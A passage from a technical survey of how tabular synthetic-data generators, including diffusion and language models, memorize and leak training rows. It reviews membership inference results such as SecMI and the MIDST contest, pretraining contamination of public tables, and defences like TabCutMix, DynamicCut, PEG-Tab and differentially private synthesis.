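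The first tests covered three models that receive example rows in the prompt and continue the table. TabPFN-v2 is a network made for tables, and the other two are general language models. Each model received 32, 64 or 128 rows from each of 35 public tables and generated the same number. Three repetitions gave 315 runs per model. The AUC here measures how well an attack distinguishes rows in the prompt from held-out rows.

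| Model | AUC, all runs | AUC, 20 highest runs | Prompt rows found with no false alarms, 20 highest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.97 | 64% |
| TabPFN-v2 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1% |

In some runs, such as TabPFN-v2 with 128 rows of baseball statistics, the string test separated prompt rows from held-out rows perfectly, while tests based on numerical distance did no better than guessing.

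Selecting the 20 highest of 315 runs makes any attack look better. With so few rows per run, random guessing would average about 0.6 in its 20 highest runs, so the figure for GPT-4o-mini is little evidence of leakage, but guessing could not produce 0.97. Ward and colleagues conclude that larger models leak more, but TabPFN-v2, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, leaked more than GPT-4o-mini.

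This is technically copying from the prompt rather than memorization, because the model never trained on the rows, but the risk to the people in them is the same. That risk was greatest when the prompt had the fewest examples, which is also when people are most likely to use this method.

Fine-tuned models leaked less. Across five tables, the string test's AUC was between 0.59 and 0.70 for RealTabFormer and between 0.50 and 0.58 for GReaT, both built on GPT-2. RealTabFormer's training includes a safeguard against rows too close to real ones, but it uses numerical distance, so it can miss copied digits. For CTGAN and TVAE, which do not write rows as text, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.51.

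Generating more rows increased the leak, as it had with the diffusion models. On one table, the AUC rose by as much as 20 points when RealTabFormer generated ten times as many rows as it had trained on. Longer rows were also easier to detect. In artificial tables, the test's success grew with the number of digits per row until it levelled off at about 100.

The string test uses only the output, and someone with access to a fine-tuned model can detect much more. *Tab-MIA* (2025) reports AUCs above 0.95 for some attacks on language models after very little fine-tuning on a table. The attacks did worse when the rows were written in wordy formats such as HTML. Neither study measures how well an attacker can reconstruct hidden values, and Golob and colleagues did not test language models, so the memorization gap for language models on the reconstruction task is still unknown.

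### Public tables that language models already know

A general language model may have been trained on a public table before anyone fine-tunes it on that table. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) distinguish three possibilities: the model may have learned facts about the table, including its column names and permitted values; learned the table's patterns well enough to make predictions; or memorized actual rows.

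Four tests can show whether a model has memorized rows of a file. In the first, the tester gives the model the file's opening rows and asks for the next ones. The second does the same with rows from a random place in the file. In the third, the tester hides a nearly unique value, such as a name, and asks the model to fill it in. In the fourth, the tester asks only for the first token of the next row. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) applied these tests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a longer study with the same main title.

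Both models could continue the opening rows of all six popular tables in the study. The tests also found evidence that the models had memorized rows from the rest of the file for four of the tables, including Iris (measurements of flowers) and Titanic (passengers). GPT-4 could reproduce all of Iris. Neither model could complete random rows of Adult or California Housing. The opening rows of popular tables often appear in programming tutorials, and this duplication probably explains why the models memorized them more often than other rows. The tests found no memorization of five tables that were new or had not been freely available online.

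Memorization also inflated the models' apparent skill. When Bordt and colleagues slightly changed the numbers and formatting of the tables, prediction accuracy fell by an average of six percentage points on the memorized tables but did not change on the new ones.

Later work has found little recall of whole rows in smaller models, except on the Iris dataset. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests on six models with downloadable weights. None completed any of 250 rows from Adult. Qwen 32B completed 182 of 250 rows from Iris, but it filled in a single missing value correctly only 9 times out of 250. It seems to have memorized the file as a sequence of text that it can continue only in the original order.

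Silvestri and colleagues then used multiple-choice questions, which can detect fainter traces of memorization. The model has to pick the missing values of a row, or the one genuine row among four altered ones. They found contamination in four of eight tables, but they count a model as contaminated if it beats random guessing on the original table, and general knowledge could be enough for that. For example, a model that has learned that husbands are usually men can rule out some false rows of Adult without having seen the table. Similarly, *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) found that GPT-4o could name the columns of a heart disease table and write realistic rows for it, which shows familiarity with the table but not recall of particular patients.

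*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found only one paper on tabular language models that explicitly addresses contamination, although many of these models rely on public tables such as Adult and Titanic. Contamination can distort privacy tests because the held-out rows may have been in the model's pretraining data. If a language model has already memorized the whole Titanic table, fine-tuning it on half of the passengers will produce a small memorization gap, because the attack will also succeed on the other half.

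## Why image and text tools transfer poorly to tables

Most tools for measuring or reducing copying in images and text depend on something that tables lack, such as a prompt, a long string or a consistent way to judge similarity. For most of these tools, though, nobody has tested whether this makes them fail on tables. The clearest exception is SecMI, a membership inference attack built for image models, which did little better than guessing on a table generator. But other attacks worked well using much the same signal without summing it into a single number.

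| Tool | What it needs | What a table lacks | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI | A total error that is lower for training examples | Many values per example | Tested: near chance |
| Exact matching | Long sequences that chance never repeats | Long rows, and numbers that recur exactly | Partly tested |
| Copy-detection embeddings | Changes that leave an example the same, such as cropping | Such changes, and values with a common meaning across tables | Argued |
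| Deduplication | Repeats that add no information | Repeated rows may be different people | Argued |
| Prompt-based detection | Predictions with and without a prompt | A free-text prompt, in most generators | Argued |
| Concept ablation | A named target and a broader anchor | Names for individual records | Argued, with one related trial |
| Anti-memorization guidance | A similarity that changes smoothly | Smooth categories, and columns that can change independently | Argued, with one related trial |

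### SecMI and the MIDST contest

SecMI, which Duan and colleagues developed in 2023, measures how accurately a diffusion model can undo a small amount of noise near a given example. The attacker first uses the model's own predictions to turn the example into a partly noised version $\tilde x_t$, without any random draws. The attack then takes one more noising step, $\phi_\theta$, and one denoising step, $\psi_\theta$, and measures how far the result is from the starting point:

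$$\text{error}_t=\left\lVert\psi_\theta\big(\phi_\theta(\tilde x_t,t),t\big)-\tilde x_t\right\rVert^2.$$

The error tends to be smaller for examples the model trained on, so the basic attack flags every example whose error is below a threshold.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Winning the MIDST Challenge*, tried SecMI on TabDDPM and got results close to random guessing. A simpler test worked better. They drew one noise vector $\epsilon_0$, added it to every row, and measured how well the model predicted it:

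$$\ell=\left\lVert\epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_0,\;t\right)-\epsilon_0\right\rVert^2.$$

Depending on which of 1,000 noise draws was used, this test ranged from no better than guessing to moderately successful. An attacker can't pick the best draw without already knowing which rows the model trained on, so Wu and colleagues used many draws at once. For each row, they computed the loss for 300 noise vectors at each of seven noise levels, which gave 2,100 numbers. They then trained a small neural network to recognize training rows from these numbers, using other models whose training rows they knew.

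| Attack on TabDDPM | AUC | Training rows found with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SecMI | near 0.5 | near 10% |
| One fixed noise vector ($t=50$) | 0.670 | 24.7% |
| Best of 1,000 noise vectors ($t=50$) | 0.726 | 36.3% |
| Network trained on many losses | 0.787 | 44.8% |

The choice of noise probably matters so much because a row has few values. If a model's errors on separate values are independent and follow a bell curve, the average squared error over $d$ values varies from one noise draw to the next by about $\sqrt{2/d}$ of its size. That is 2.6% for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 71% for a row with four numerical columns. If the error is 10% lower for training examples, a single draw can reveal the difference for the image but not for the row. Averaging 300 draws reduces the variation for the row to about 4%. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the true contrast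 between images and rows is smaller, but in the same direction. SecMI makes no random draws, so it gets only one reading per row at each noise level and cannot reduce the variation by averaging.

A second study suggests that adding up the errors across columns also hides the signal. *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cheng and Bahmani, 2025) tested SecMI on TabDDPM with two tables, Shoppers and Default, leaving out the categorical columns because the method works only with Gaussian noise. A threshold on the summed errors again did about as well as guessing. The study then gave the error for each column separately to a neural network, as a stronger version of SecMI does with the pixels of an image. The AUC was 0.97 on Shoppers and 0.83 on Default. Some columns had consistently lower errors for training rows while others showed no difference, so summing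 diluted the signal from the useful columns.

Their network learned from a fifth of the target model's own records, labelled as training rows or not, and an outsider would rarely have that data. Even so, the result narrows the claim that SecMI fails on tables, because the errors SecMI measures can reveal training rows when a threshold on their sum does not.

The attack by Wu and colleagues won all four tracks of the MIDST contest, which Canada's Vector Institute ran from December 2024 to February 2025. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 700 submissions from 71 participants. The organizers trained each model on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. Contestants could practise on 30 models with known training rows, then had to identify the training rows of 20 others. They had access to the model itself in the white-box tracks, but only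 to its synthetic table in the black-box tracks. The multi-table tracks added linked tables, such as accounts and loans. The scores below are the share of training rows found at a 10% false-alarm rate, so guessing scores 10%.

| Track | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, single table | 46% | 39% |
| White-box, multi-table | 35% | none clearly above guessing |
| Black-box, single table | 25% | 22% |
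| Black-box, multi-table | 23% | 20% |

The runner-up in the first track adapted a gradient-based attack on image models, so some image tools do transfer. The runner-up in the last track, described in *MIA-EPT* (2025), was designed for tables.

Linked tables also give attackers a signal that has no obvious counterpart in a collection of separate pictures. *FERMI* (Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues, 2026) extended the winning attack by training it on records joined to related ones, such as patients joined to their prescriptions. Once trained, the attack needs only the target's row from one table. It raised the share of training rows found by up to 53% with access to the model and up to 22% without.

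These results don't show whether TabSyn is safe. Both of Cheng and Bahmani's attacks had an AUC below 0.51 on it, but most contestants attacked TabDDPM instead.

### Exact matches and copy-detection embeddings

The standard extraction test for text requires 50 matching tokens, because chance almost never produces a match that long. For tables, an exact match is too strict for some rows and too loose for others. A generator that has memorized a bill of €18,206.40 may output €18,206.38, and an exact test would miss the copy. The test could also mistake common rows for copies, since a combination of categories that 1% of the population shares should appear about 100 times in 10,000 synthetic rows even if the generator has memorized no records.

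*PEG-Tab* (Li, Liu and Khalil, 2026) measured exact copies and near-copies from four generators trained on five tables. On average, 0.5% of the synthetic rows matched a training row exactly, while 7.8% were close enough to count as near-copies. An exact-match test would therefore have missed most of the suspicious rows. Some of these rows are probably chance matches, because MST, a differentially private method, still produced 2.3% near-copies at $\varepsilon=1$, a setting that tightly limits any one record's influence on the output.

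Copy-detection embeddings such as SSCD can match images that differ slightly because they are trained on changes, such as cropping, that leave a picture recognizably the same. Few such changes exist for tables. Reordering the columns preserves a patient's record, but replacing the diagnosis makes it a different record. Columns also vary from table to table, so a distance learned from hospital records has no clear meaning for bank transactions.

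A single network can still handle tables with different columns. *CDMD* (2026) describes a diffusion model trained on many tables at once, with a noising process set up for each table's column types. This suggests that some shared representation of tables is possible. But a copy detector, unlike a generator, also needs a given distance between two rows to mean roughly the same thing in every table. A data owner could instead train an embedding for one table, and TabSyn's encoder already produces something similar. The owner would then have to use held-out rows to set a new threshold for each table.

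### Repeated rows

Deduplication works for text because a second copy of a news article adds almost no information. In a table, however, identical rows may describe different people, and removing one changes the statistics that the synthetic table is supposed to preserve.

A table of 1,000 people with two columns, sex and whether the person smokes, can contain only four different rows. If 200 of the people smoke, and both smokers and non-smokers include men and women, removing repeats leaves four rows, two of which describe smokers, so the share of smokers rises from 20% to 50%. Wider tables contain fewer repeated rows, so the distortion is usually smaller, but removing repeats always reduces the share of the most common records.

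Tables also contain real duplicates, for instance when a hospital enters the same patient twice. The hospital can find these by patient number before it removes that column for training. Web pages have no such identifier, so in this respect tables are easier to deduplicate than text.

Deduplication would also keep many of the rows that seem most exposed. Fang and colleagues found that removing the training rows that the model appeared to copy most often reduced measured memorization much more than removing the same share of rows at random. Their measure, the relative distance ratio, can't detect a copy of a row that occurs twice in the training data. The rows they identified therefore had no exact duplicates, and deduplication would have kept them all.

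### Prompts and named concepts

The noise-prediction gap is the difference between an image model's noise predictions with and without a prompt. Most diffusion models for single tables generate whole rows from noise alone, so they make only one prediction and the gap can't be calculated.

*TabDiff* (2024) is a partial exception because it includes a form of classifier-free guidance in which the values of some columns replace the prompt. A user can ask for rows with a particular occupation, for example, and a tester could measure how much this condition changes the model's predictions. But a caption that triggers copying may fit only one training image, whereas an occupation may fit thousands of training rows, so the condition would have to specify many columns to single out one person.

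The categorical columns would also need a different measure. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) points out that TabDiff masks categorical values, so these columns have no noise-prediction error. The model's loss for them is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the true category. A detector could compare these probabilities with and without the condition, but that would be a new method with its own thresholds.

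Methods that correct copying during generation also have less to adjust in table generators. According to Huang and colleagues, such methods for image models adjust the prompt, its embedding, the attention weights, the guidance scale or the starting noise. An unconditional generator has no prompt, embedding or guidance scale. It does have starting noise, but in models like TabDiff and CDMD, only the numerical columns start from noise. The categorical columns all start out masked, so their starting point is the same for every row.

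Concept ablation requires a name for the concept it removes, such as "Grumpy Cat", and a broader anchor concept to replace it. A patient's record has no such name. The closest equivalent would be a rare category. For example, only one person in the Adult dataset has the value "Holland-Netherlands". A data owner could retrain a generator to output "Germany" instead, which would hide that person's most revealing value. But the generator could still copy the person's other columns, and the synthetic table would misstate where people come from.

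Unlearning methods that target individual examples would suit tables better, because they don't need a name for what they remove. According to *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025), current methods for diffusion models focus on removing classes or features from models that take a prompt or label. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) studies how to remove individual images, including from models that take no prompt. A similar approach might work for rows.

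No published study appears to have tried concept ablation on a table generator. The closest, *When Retain Constraints Conflict* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2026), tested unlearning in language models that classify rows. It trained Qwen 2.5 models to predict a label from a row written as text, such as whether a person in the Adult dataset has a high income. It then applied four standard unlearning methods to remove the influence of a group of rows, and compared the results with a model retrained without those rows.

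The unlearning methods did badly when the removed rows closely resembled the remaining ones. On Adult, a membership inference attack on the 3-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.575 before unlearning and 0.423 after retraining. One method left the AUC almost unchanged, at 0.568. The other three pushed it down to about 0.1, which is worse than not unlearning at all, because an attacker could reverse the guesses and be right most of the time.

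Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rows' shared format. Two records have the same column names and often similar values, so an update that removes one also affects the predictions the method is trying to preserve for the other. Their results partly support this explanation. When the removed rows were more distinctive, one standard method came within 0.04 of the retrained model's AUC, but others still failed. The models only predicted labels, so the study does not show whether a generator would stop copying the removed rows.

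### Steering a row away from its neighbour

Anti-memorization guidance pushes an emerging image away from its nearest training image, using the gradient of their similarity. A categorical column has no gradient, because a value can't move slightly from "married" towards "divorced". *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes this as a general obstacle to guided diffusion on tables, but proposes a workaround that needs only small changes to existing models. TabSyn's codes are continuous, so they have gradients.

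Dependencies between columns are a harder problem. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) explains that the Adult dataset records education twice, as a label and as a number, and that only 16 pairs are valid. Suppose a row being generated is too close to a training row that has a bachelor's degree and the matching number, 13. Under the mixed distance used for the memorization ratio, changing one category adds as much as the largest possible difference across all the numerical columns together. The quickest way to increase the distance is therefore to change a category, for example by turning the label into "Doctorate" while the number stays at 13, but this makes the row invalid. A small push to an image changes some of its colours and shapes but usually leaves a plausible picture.

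Table generators break rules like this even when nothing pushes them to. For example, TabDiff sometimes pairs an education label with the wrong number. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) found that standard generators often violate a table's constraints, in some cases in more than 95% of rows. Others do much better, and *Preserving logical and functional dependencies in synthetic tabular data* (2024) ranks TabDDPM among the three best models it compared.

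Invalid rows can also be repaired. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* adds a layer that adjusts each row to satisfy a list of constraints, and the layer works on models that are already trained. A sampler could push a row away from a neighbouring training record and then repair it, although the repair might move the row back towards that record. There appears to be no published trial of guidance on tables, so it is unknown whether guidance would ruin more rows than it saved. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* mentions concept ablation and anti-memorization guidance as related work, but its experiments compare only methods that alter the training data.

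PEG-Tab comes closest to such a trial. It gives each generated row a risk score based on rare values and closeness to training rows, then makes two alternatives by rewriting the columns that contribute most to the score. It picks one of the three versions at random, favoring lower scores. If that version still scores too high, PEG-Tab repeats the process up to twice more before discarding the row. For TabDDPM, it regenerates the risky columns while keeping the others close to their original values.

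Across all four generators, PEG-Tab reduced near-copies from 7.8% to 2.7%, close to the level of the differentially private method. Generating three times as many rows and discarding the risky ones left 5.1%. But the trial is weak evidence about steering diffusion models, because TabDDPM produced almost no near-copies to begin with. Li and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack that was not used to design the score, and PEG-Tab did not change the attack's success. The attack's AUC was only 0.506 before the correction, so it had detected hardly any leakage for PEG-Tab to remove.

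### What does transfer

The theory of the optimal denoiser applies directly to diffusion on numerical columns or on TabSyn's codes. Similarly, a model of masked categories minimizes its loss on a finite table by predicting each category with the frequency it has among the training rows that match the visible values. If the only visible values are "aged 83" and "Fabry disease", and one training row matches them, the best prediction for every hidden category is that patient's own value. A model that reached this optimum would complete the patient's record, much as a language model completes a memorized passage from a long enough prefix.

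The effect of data size also carries over to tables, and it can be large. Cheng and Bahmani trained TabDDPM on about 27,000 rows of the Default dataset, and their attack found 5.7% of the training rows at a false alarm rate of 1%. When they cut the training set to about 11,000 rows, the attack found 94.4% of the training rows.

Differential privacy suits tables better than text because it protects individual records. In a table with one row per person, this protects each person, whereas a long document may be split into many sequences that are protected separately. The guarantee is weaker when one person has many rows, as in bank transactions, unless the developer protects all of that person's rows together. Developers can also use differential privacy with different kinds of generator. For example, the survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) describes a language model trained from scratch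 on table rows with DP-SGD.

The loss of quality carries over as well, but it depends on the privacy setting, $\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues scored how well models trained on synthetic rows made predictions about real ones. MST scored 0.307 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.630 at $\varepsilon=8$, compared with an average of 0.561 for the four ordinary generators. The score averages very different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

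Text methods work best when the generator writes rows as text. A tester can prompt such a model with the start of a record, or measure string distance as Ward and colleagues did. Comparisons with a reference model also work for tables. *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) tests ConTextTab, a model that makes predictions from example rows in its input, by comparing its fit to a row before and after fine-tuning. This way, a row that was already easy to predict before fine-tuning doesn't count as memorized.

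The Goldfish loss may be harder to transfer, even to rows written as text. It ignores a token if a hash of the 13 tokens before it is low. The same 13 tokens rarely recur together in ordinary text but often do in rows with a fixed format. The words "age is 39, occupation is clerk, marital status is" could appear in hundreds of records. If their hash were low, the loss would ignore the marital status of every 39-year-old clerk in the table, and the model would have to predict it from other rows.

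## Methods built to reduce memorization in tables

Some methods made for tables change the training rows, and others correct the rows a generator produces. Both reduce the number of synthetic rows that resemble a real record, but there is little evidence that they stop privacy attacks. Differentially private synthesis, which builds the synthetic table from noisy statistics, limits how well any privacy attack can work. On a large table, it can do this with little loss of accuracy.

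### Swapping columns between rows

TabCutMix creates new training rows by combining columns from two real ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* introduced it as a version of CutMix, an image technique that pastes a patch of one picture into another. The method draws two rows, $x_A$ and $x_B$, from the same class, such as people with low incomes. The new row is

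$$\tilde x=m\odot x_A+(1-m)\odot x_B,$$

where the mask $m$ has one entry per column and $\odot$ multiplies column by column. An entry of 1 takes the value from A, and 0 takes it from B. For each new row, the method draws a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and each entry of the mask is then 1 with probability $\lambda$. Here is an example with two people who both have low incomes:

| | Age | Education | Education number | Occupation | Weekly hours |
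|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 52 | Bachelor's | 13 | manager | 45 |
| Row B | 24 | High school | 9 | clerk | 30 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New row | 52 | Bachelor's | 9 | clerk | 45 |

The new row describes neither person, but it is invalid because a bachelor's degree should have the number 13. TabCutMixPlus avoids many such errors by grouping strongly correlated columns and moving each group together. In this example, it would take both education values from A or both from B.

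Some of the new rows are exact copies of A or B. Because $\lambda$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the number of columns taken from A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $d$, the total number of columns, so the probability of a copy is $2/(d+1)$. For the 14 columns of Adult besides income, that is 13%. If TabCutMixPlus sorted those columns into nine groups and drew the groups in the same way, the probability would be 20%, which may be one reason it often reduces measured copying less than TabCutMix.

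The study compared the two methods with Mixup, which averages two rows, and SMOTE, which places a new row between a real row and one of its near neighbours. The table gives TabDDPM's memorization ratio, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Default | Shoppers | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.33% | 31.37% | 31.01% |
| With Mixup | 18.46% | 27.45% | 30.04% |
| With SMOTE | 17.46% | 26.64% | 28.98% |
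| With TabCutMix | 16.76% | 25.56% | 27.55% |
| With TabCutMixPlus | 18.00% | 28.51% | 26.10% |

TabCutMix beat Mixup and SMOTE on all three tables. TabCutMixPlus did better than TabCutMix only on Adult, where its results varied by about two points between runs. On Default and Shoppers, it did worse than SMOTE. More mixing helps only up to a point. With TabSyn on Default, the strongest setting lowered the memorization ratio from 20.11% to 15.34%, so about three quarters of the measured copying remained.

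Both methods also make the synthetic rows cover less of the real data's variety. For TabDDPM on the Default dataset, beta-recall, which measures this coverage, fell from 44.4% to 38.7% with TabCutMix and to 41.9% with TabCutMixPlus. Another score measures how well the synthetic table preserves relationships between pairs of columns. SMOTE lowered it from 94% to 29%, while both swapping methods kept it above 91%.

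It is unclear how much of the improvement is better privacy, because the memorization ratio counts many chance matches. A generated row seldom counts as memorized unless it matches some training row in every categorical column. With swapped columns, the generator learns new combinations of categories that match no training row, so the memorization ratio would probably fall even for a generator that had memorized nothing. The distance ratios fit this explanation, since most of TabSyn's generated rows had a distance ratio near zero or near one, and TabCutMixPlus moved some from the low end to the high end.

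The DCR share doesn't show whether TabCutMix protects people either. For TabDDPM on Default, it was 49.1% before TabCutMix and 50.2% after, both about what chance would produce. The study's main comparisons rely on these distance measures. Testing for protection would require a privacy attack on training and held-out records, using models trained with and without the swapping.

Swapping also can't prevent a value that identifies someone by itself from leaking, because it moves values between rows but keeps them in the table. The mixed rows can still contain "Holland-Netherlands", which identifies one person in the Adult dataset.

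### Removing the rows a model copies most

Fang and colleagues tried removing the training rows that a model seems to copy. They used the distance ratio to classify each of TabDDPM's generated rows as a copy or not, then counted the copies of each training row. Most training rows had few copies or none, and a small group had many.

Some of that tail could appear without any memorization. If a training row is far from all the others, almost any row generated near it counts as a copy, whereas rows generated near a training row in a crowded region rarely do.

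Fang and colleagues tested whether the most-copied rows matter by removing them from the Adult dataset, retraining TabDDPM, and comparing the result with that of removing random rows.

| Share of rows removed | Ratio after removing random rows | Ratio after removing the most-copied rows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.33% | 31.33% |
| 5% | 31.82% | 26.12% |
| 10% | 26.35% | 19.35% |
| 20% | 27.63% | 19.86% |

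Removing the most-copied 10% of rows cut the ratio by 38%, compared with 16% for a random 10%. Removing the most-copied 20% cut it by 37%, so removing twice as many rows brought no further gain. The results for random rows are odd, because a smaller training set normally leads to more copying. They suggest that the ratio can vary by several points between runs, though probably not by the 12 points it fell when the most-copied 10% was removed.

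This test needs a fully trained model to identify the rows. DynamicCut, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, identifies them early in training:

1. Train the generator for a limited number of epochs, or passes over the data (600 for Default and 2,000 for Shoppers), and generate rows along the way.
2. At each epoch, take the generated rows nearest to a given training row and compute their Mem-AUC. This equals one minus their average distance ratio, so it is high if they are much closer to this row than to any other.
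3. Average the highest tenth of each training row's values over the epochs to get its score.
4. Remove the 10% of rows with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

DynamicCut works much less well than the removal test suggests. For TabDDPM, it cut the ratio by 3% on Default, 7% on Shoppers and 14% on Adult. The Adult figure is slightly below the 16% from removing a random 10% of rows, though the two come from separate runs. Noise in the scores may be one reason. If only one generated row lies nearest to a training row at some epoch, the value depends on that row alone, and averaging the highest tenth favours training rows with a few values that are high by chance.

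Combining DynamicCut with TabCutMix lowered the ratio further, to 15.79% on Default, 24.24% on Shoppers and 26.27% on Adult. But the gain depends heavily on the settings. On Shoppers, the combination reduced the ratio by 22.7% with the default settings, compared with 18.5% for TabCutMix alone. Scoring rows over 2,100 epochs instead of 2,000 shrank the reduction to 10.4%, and removing 5% or 20% of the rows instead of 10% shrank it to 9.4% or 6.3%, respectively. Every non-default setting tested on Shoppers did worse than TabCutMix alone. Fang and colleagues suggest that scoring over more epochs dilutes the early signal. Variation between runs seems at least as likely an explanation, since it is hard to see why 100 more epochs would dilute the signal so much.

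They also report that removing rows flagged by one model can reduce memorization in another. CTGAN's memorization ratio on Adult fell by 9.1% when it was trained with TabCutMix and without the rows TabDDPM had flagged. TabCutMix alone reduced it by 8.7%.

### Who gets removed, and who is exposed next

Removing someone's record stops the generator from copying it, but may expose other people. In a 2022 study of image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues removed the training examples most vulnerable to membership inference and retrained the models. Some examples that had been safe then became vulnerable, which they called the privacy onion effect.

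The same could happen in a table. Suppose a hospital has two patients with Fabry disease, whose records are similar. If the hospital removes one record, the generator can learn about the disease only from the other. A ratio for the whole table would not reveal this. In the removal test, taking out a second tenth of the rows brought no benefit. Newly exposed rows may have replaced the old ones, but the smaller training set could also explain the result. A direct test would attack the remaining people's records before and after the removal.

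Removal can also distort the synthetic table. Rows far from all others are the most likely to be flagged, and they tend to describe unusual people. In Adult, 10% of the rows is about 3,000 people. After DynamicCut, TabDDPM's beta-recall on Adult fell from 51.5% to 45.5%, which suggests a loss of variety, but classifiers trained on the synthetic rows predicted income almost as well as before. An average over the whole table is a poor measure of the effect on small groups. In Golob and colleagues' tests, TabDDPM exposed American Indian and Alaska Native people far more than white people. A method that removed the most exposed records could remove many of theirs, and the synthetic table would then be of little use for studying them.

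### Repairing rows before release

A data owner who can't retrain a generator can still rewrite its risky rows. PEG-Tab, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, finds them with a risk score that has three parts. The first is high for exact copies and rare values, and the second for rows that lie close to a training row or have unusual combinations of values. The third compares the average distance to nearby training rows, $\bar d_{\text{train}}$, with the average distance to nearby reference rows that the generator never saw:

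$$E_{\text{dens}}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{train}}}{\bar d_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

If the training rows are 0.1 away on average and the reference rows are 0.4 away, this part is 0.75. If both sets are equally close, it is zero, so the reference rows act as a held-out control.

When PEG-Tab chooses between a row and its two rewritten versions, the probability of picking a version with score $E$ is proportional to $e^{-\lambda E}$. With $\lambda=2$, a score of 0.9 for the original, and scores of 0.4 and 0.3 for the rewritten versions, it would pick the original 14% of the time and the rewritten versions 39% and 47%.

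Three steps work only in combination: rewriting risky rows, favouring low scores, and rejecting rows that are still risky. In one set of runs, 7.0% of the untreated rows were near-copies. Rejecting risky rows without rewriting them left 6.6%, and rewriting them without the other steps left 6.7%. The full procedure left 3.9%. In the main tests, the full procedure also removed the few exact copies.

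Li and colleagues tested PEG-Tab with only one independent attack, which was too weak to show whether the method protects people. They did not test an attacker who can draw many tables from the same generator. Such an attacker might notice that rows close to a real record are unusually rare, and the repair itself would then leak information. They also warn that repairs may change rare categories and small groups more than others.

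### Changing digits in generated text

Ward and colleagues tested two defences against copied digits in tables written by language models. The Digit Modifier changes digits at random after generation. For a value $x$ in a column whose largest absolute value is $x_{\max}$, it replaces each digit with probability

$$p=p_{\min}+(p_{\max}-p_{\min})\frac{|x|}{x_{\max}}.$$

With limits of 5% and 25% and a largest bill of €100,000, each digit of €18,206 would change with a probability of about 8.6%, and the amount would stay the same 64% of the time. But the first digit is as likely to change as the last. In an artificial table with values close to 300, replacing the 3 with a 7 produces a value that never occurs in the real data. The synthetic table became much less realistic as the protection increased.

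The second defence acts while the model is writing. At each step, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The Tendency-based Logit Processor rescales the logits to run from 0 to 1, raises each to the power $1/t$, and scales them back. Suppose the logits run from 0 to 10, the memorized digit has a logit of 10, and another digit has a logit of 6. The model is then about 55 times as likely to write the memorized digit as the other one. With $t=2$, the other digit's logit rises to 7.7, and the memorized digit is only about 10 times as likely. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, so the model still follows most of the patterns it has learned.

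Ward and colleagues tried this on RealTabFormer, the fine-tuned model that leaked most, using the artificial table and a table of protein measurements. The AUC of their string attack fell from as much as 0.79 to 0.55, but they had raised $t$ until that same attack scored below a set limit, so the drop follows from how they chose $t$. The more informative finding is that the synthetic data kept its quality, staying about as close to the real data as before. They did not test other attacks, or an attacker who knows about the defence.

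### Differentially private tables

MST and AIM generate tables from noisy counts instead of training on individual rows. They count how many rows have each combination of values in a few columns, such as education and occupation, and add random noise to each count. Then they fit a probability model to the noisy counts and draw synthetic rows from it. AIM chooses which columns to count step by step, based on which counts its model still gets wrong.

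*CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026) instead fixes the list of counts in advance and publishes them in a file that the data owner can check first. For Adult, it splits people into 12 groups by education and weekly hours, such as graduates who work 40 hours a week. It uses $\varepsilon=0.04$ for the size of each group, which means adding noise with a scale of $1/0.04=25$, and it published a size of 762 for the group of graduates. Adding or removing one person changes the probability of any published size by at most about 4%. The income split and the distributions of the 14 other columns use another 1.568, and income rates for smaller subgroups use the remaining 0.392, for a total of $\varepsilon=2$.

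Noise like this also protects people with unique values. The noise added to single-column counts has a scale of about 10, so the noisy count for a country with one person in the data looks almost the same as the count for a country with none.

Once the noisy counts exist, anyone can generate any number of rows from them without weakening the privacy guarantee, whereas publishing more rows from an ordinary generator leaks more information about its training data.

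The guarantee only limits the share of training records that any membership attack can identify at a given false alarm rate. The table shows this limit for attacks that wrongly flag 10% of records outside the training set.

| $\varepsilon$ | Most training records an attack could find |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

A guarantee of $\varepsilon=2$ would not rule out an attack as strong as the winner of the MIDST contest, which found 46% of the training records of an ordinary TabDDPM model. Actual leaks appear to be much smaller than such guarantees allow. Golob and colleagues measured memorization gaps close to zero for private methods, and Nnona reports that the strongest attack on CoRTeC stayed far below the limit set by its guarantee.

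Nnona also measured how useful private tables are. The AUC column below shows how well classifiers trained on 1,000 rows from each source predict the incomes of real people in Adult. The last column shows how far each table's pairs of columns are from the real data, and lower is better. The private methods all used $\varepsilon=2$.

| Source of the 1,000 rows | AUC | Error on pairs of columns |
|---|---|---|
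| Real records | 0.883 | 0.061 |
| CoRTeC, automatic settings | 0.884 | 0.081 |
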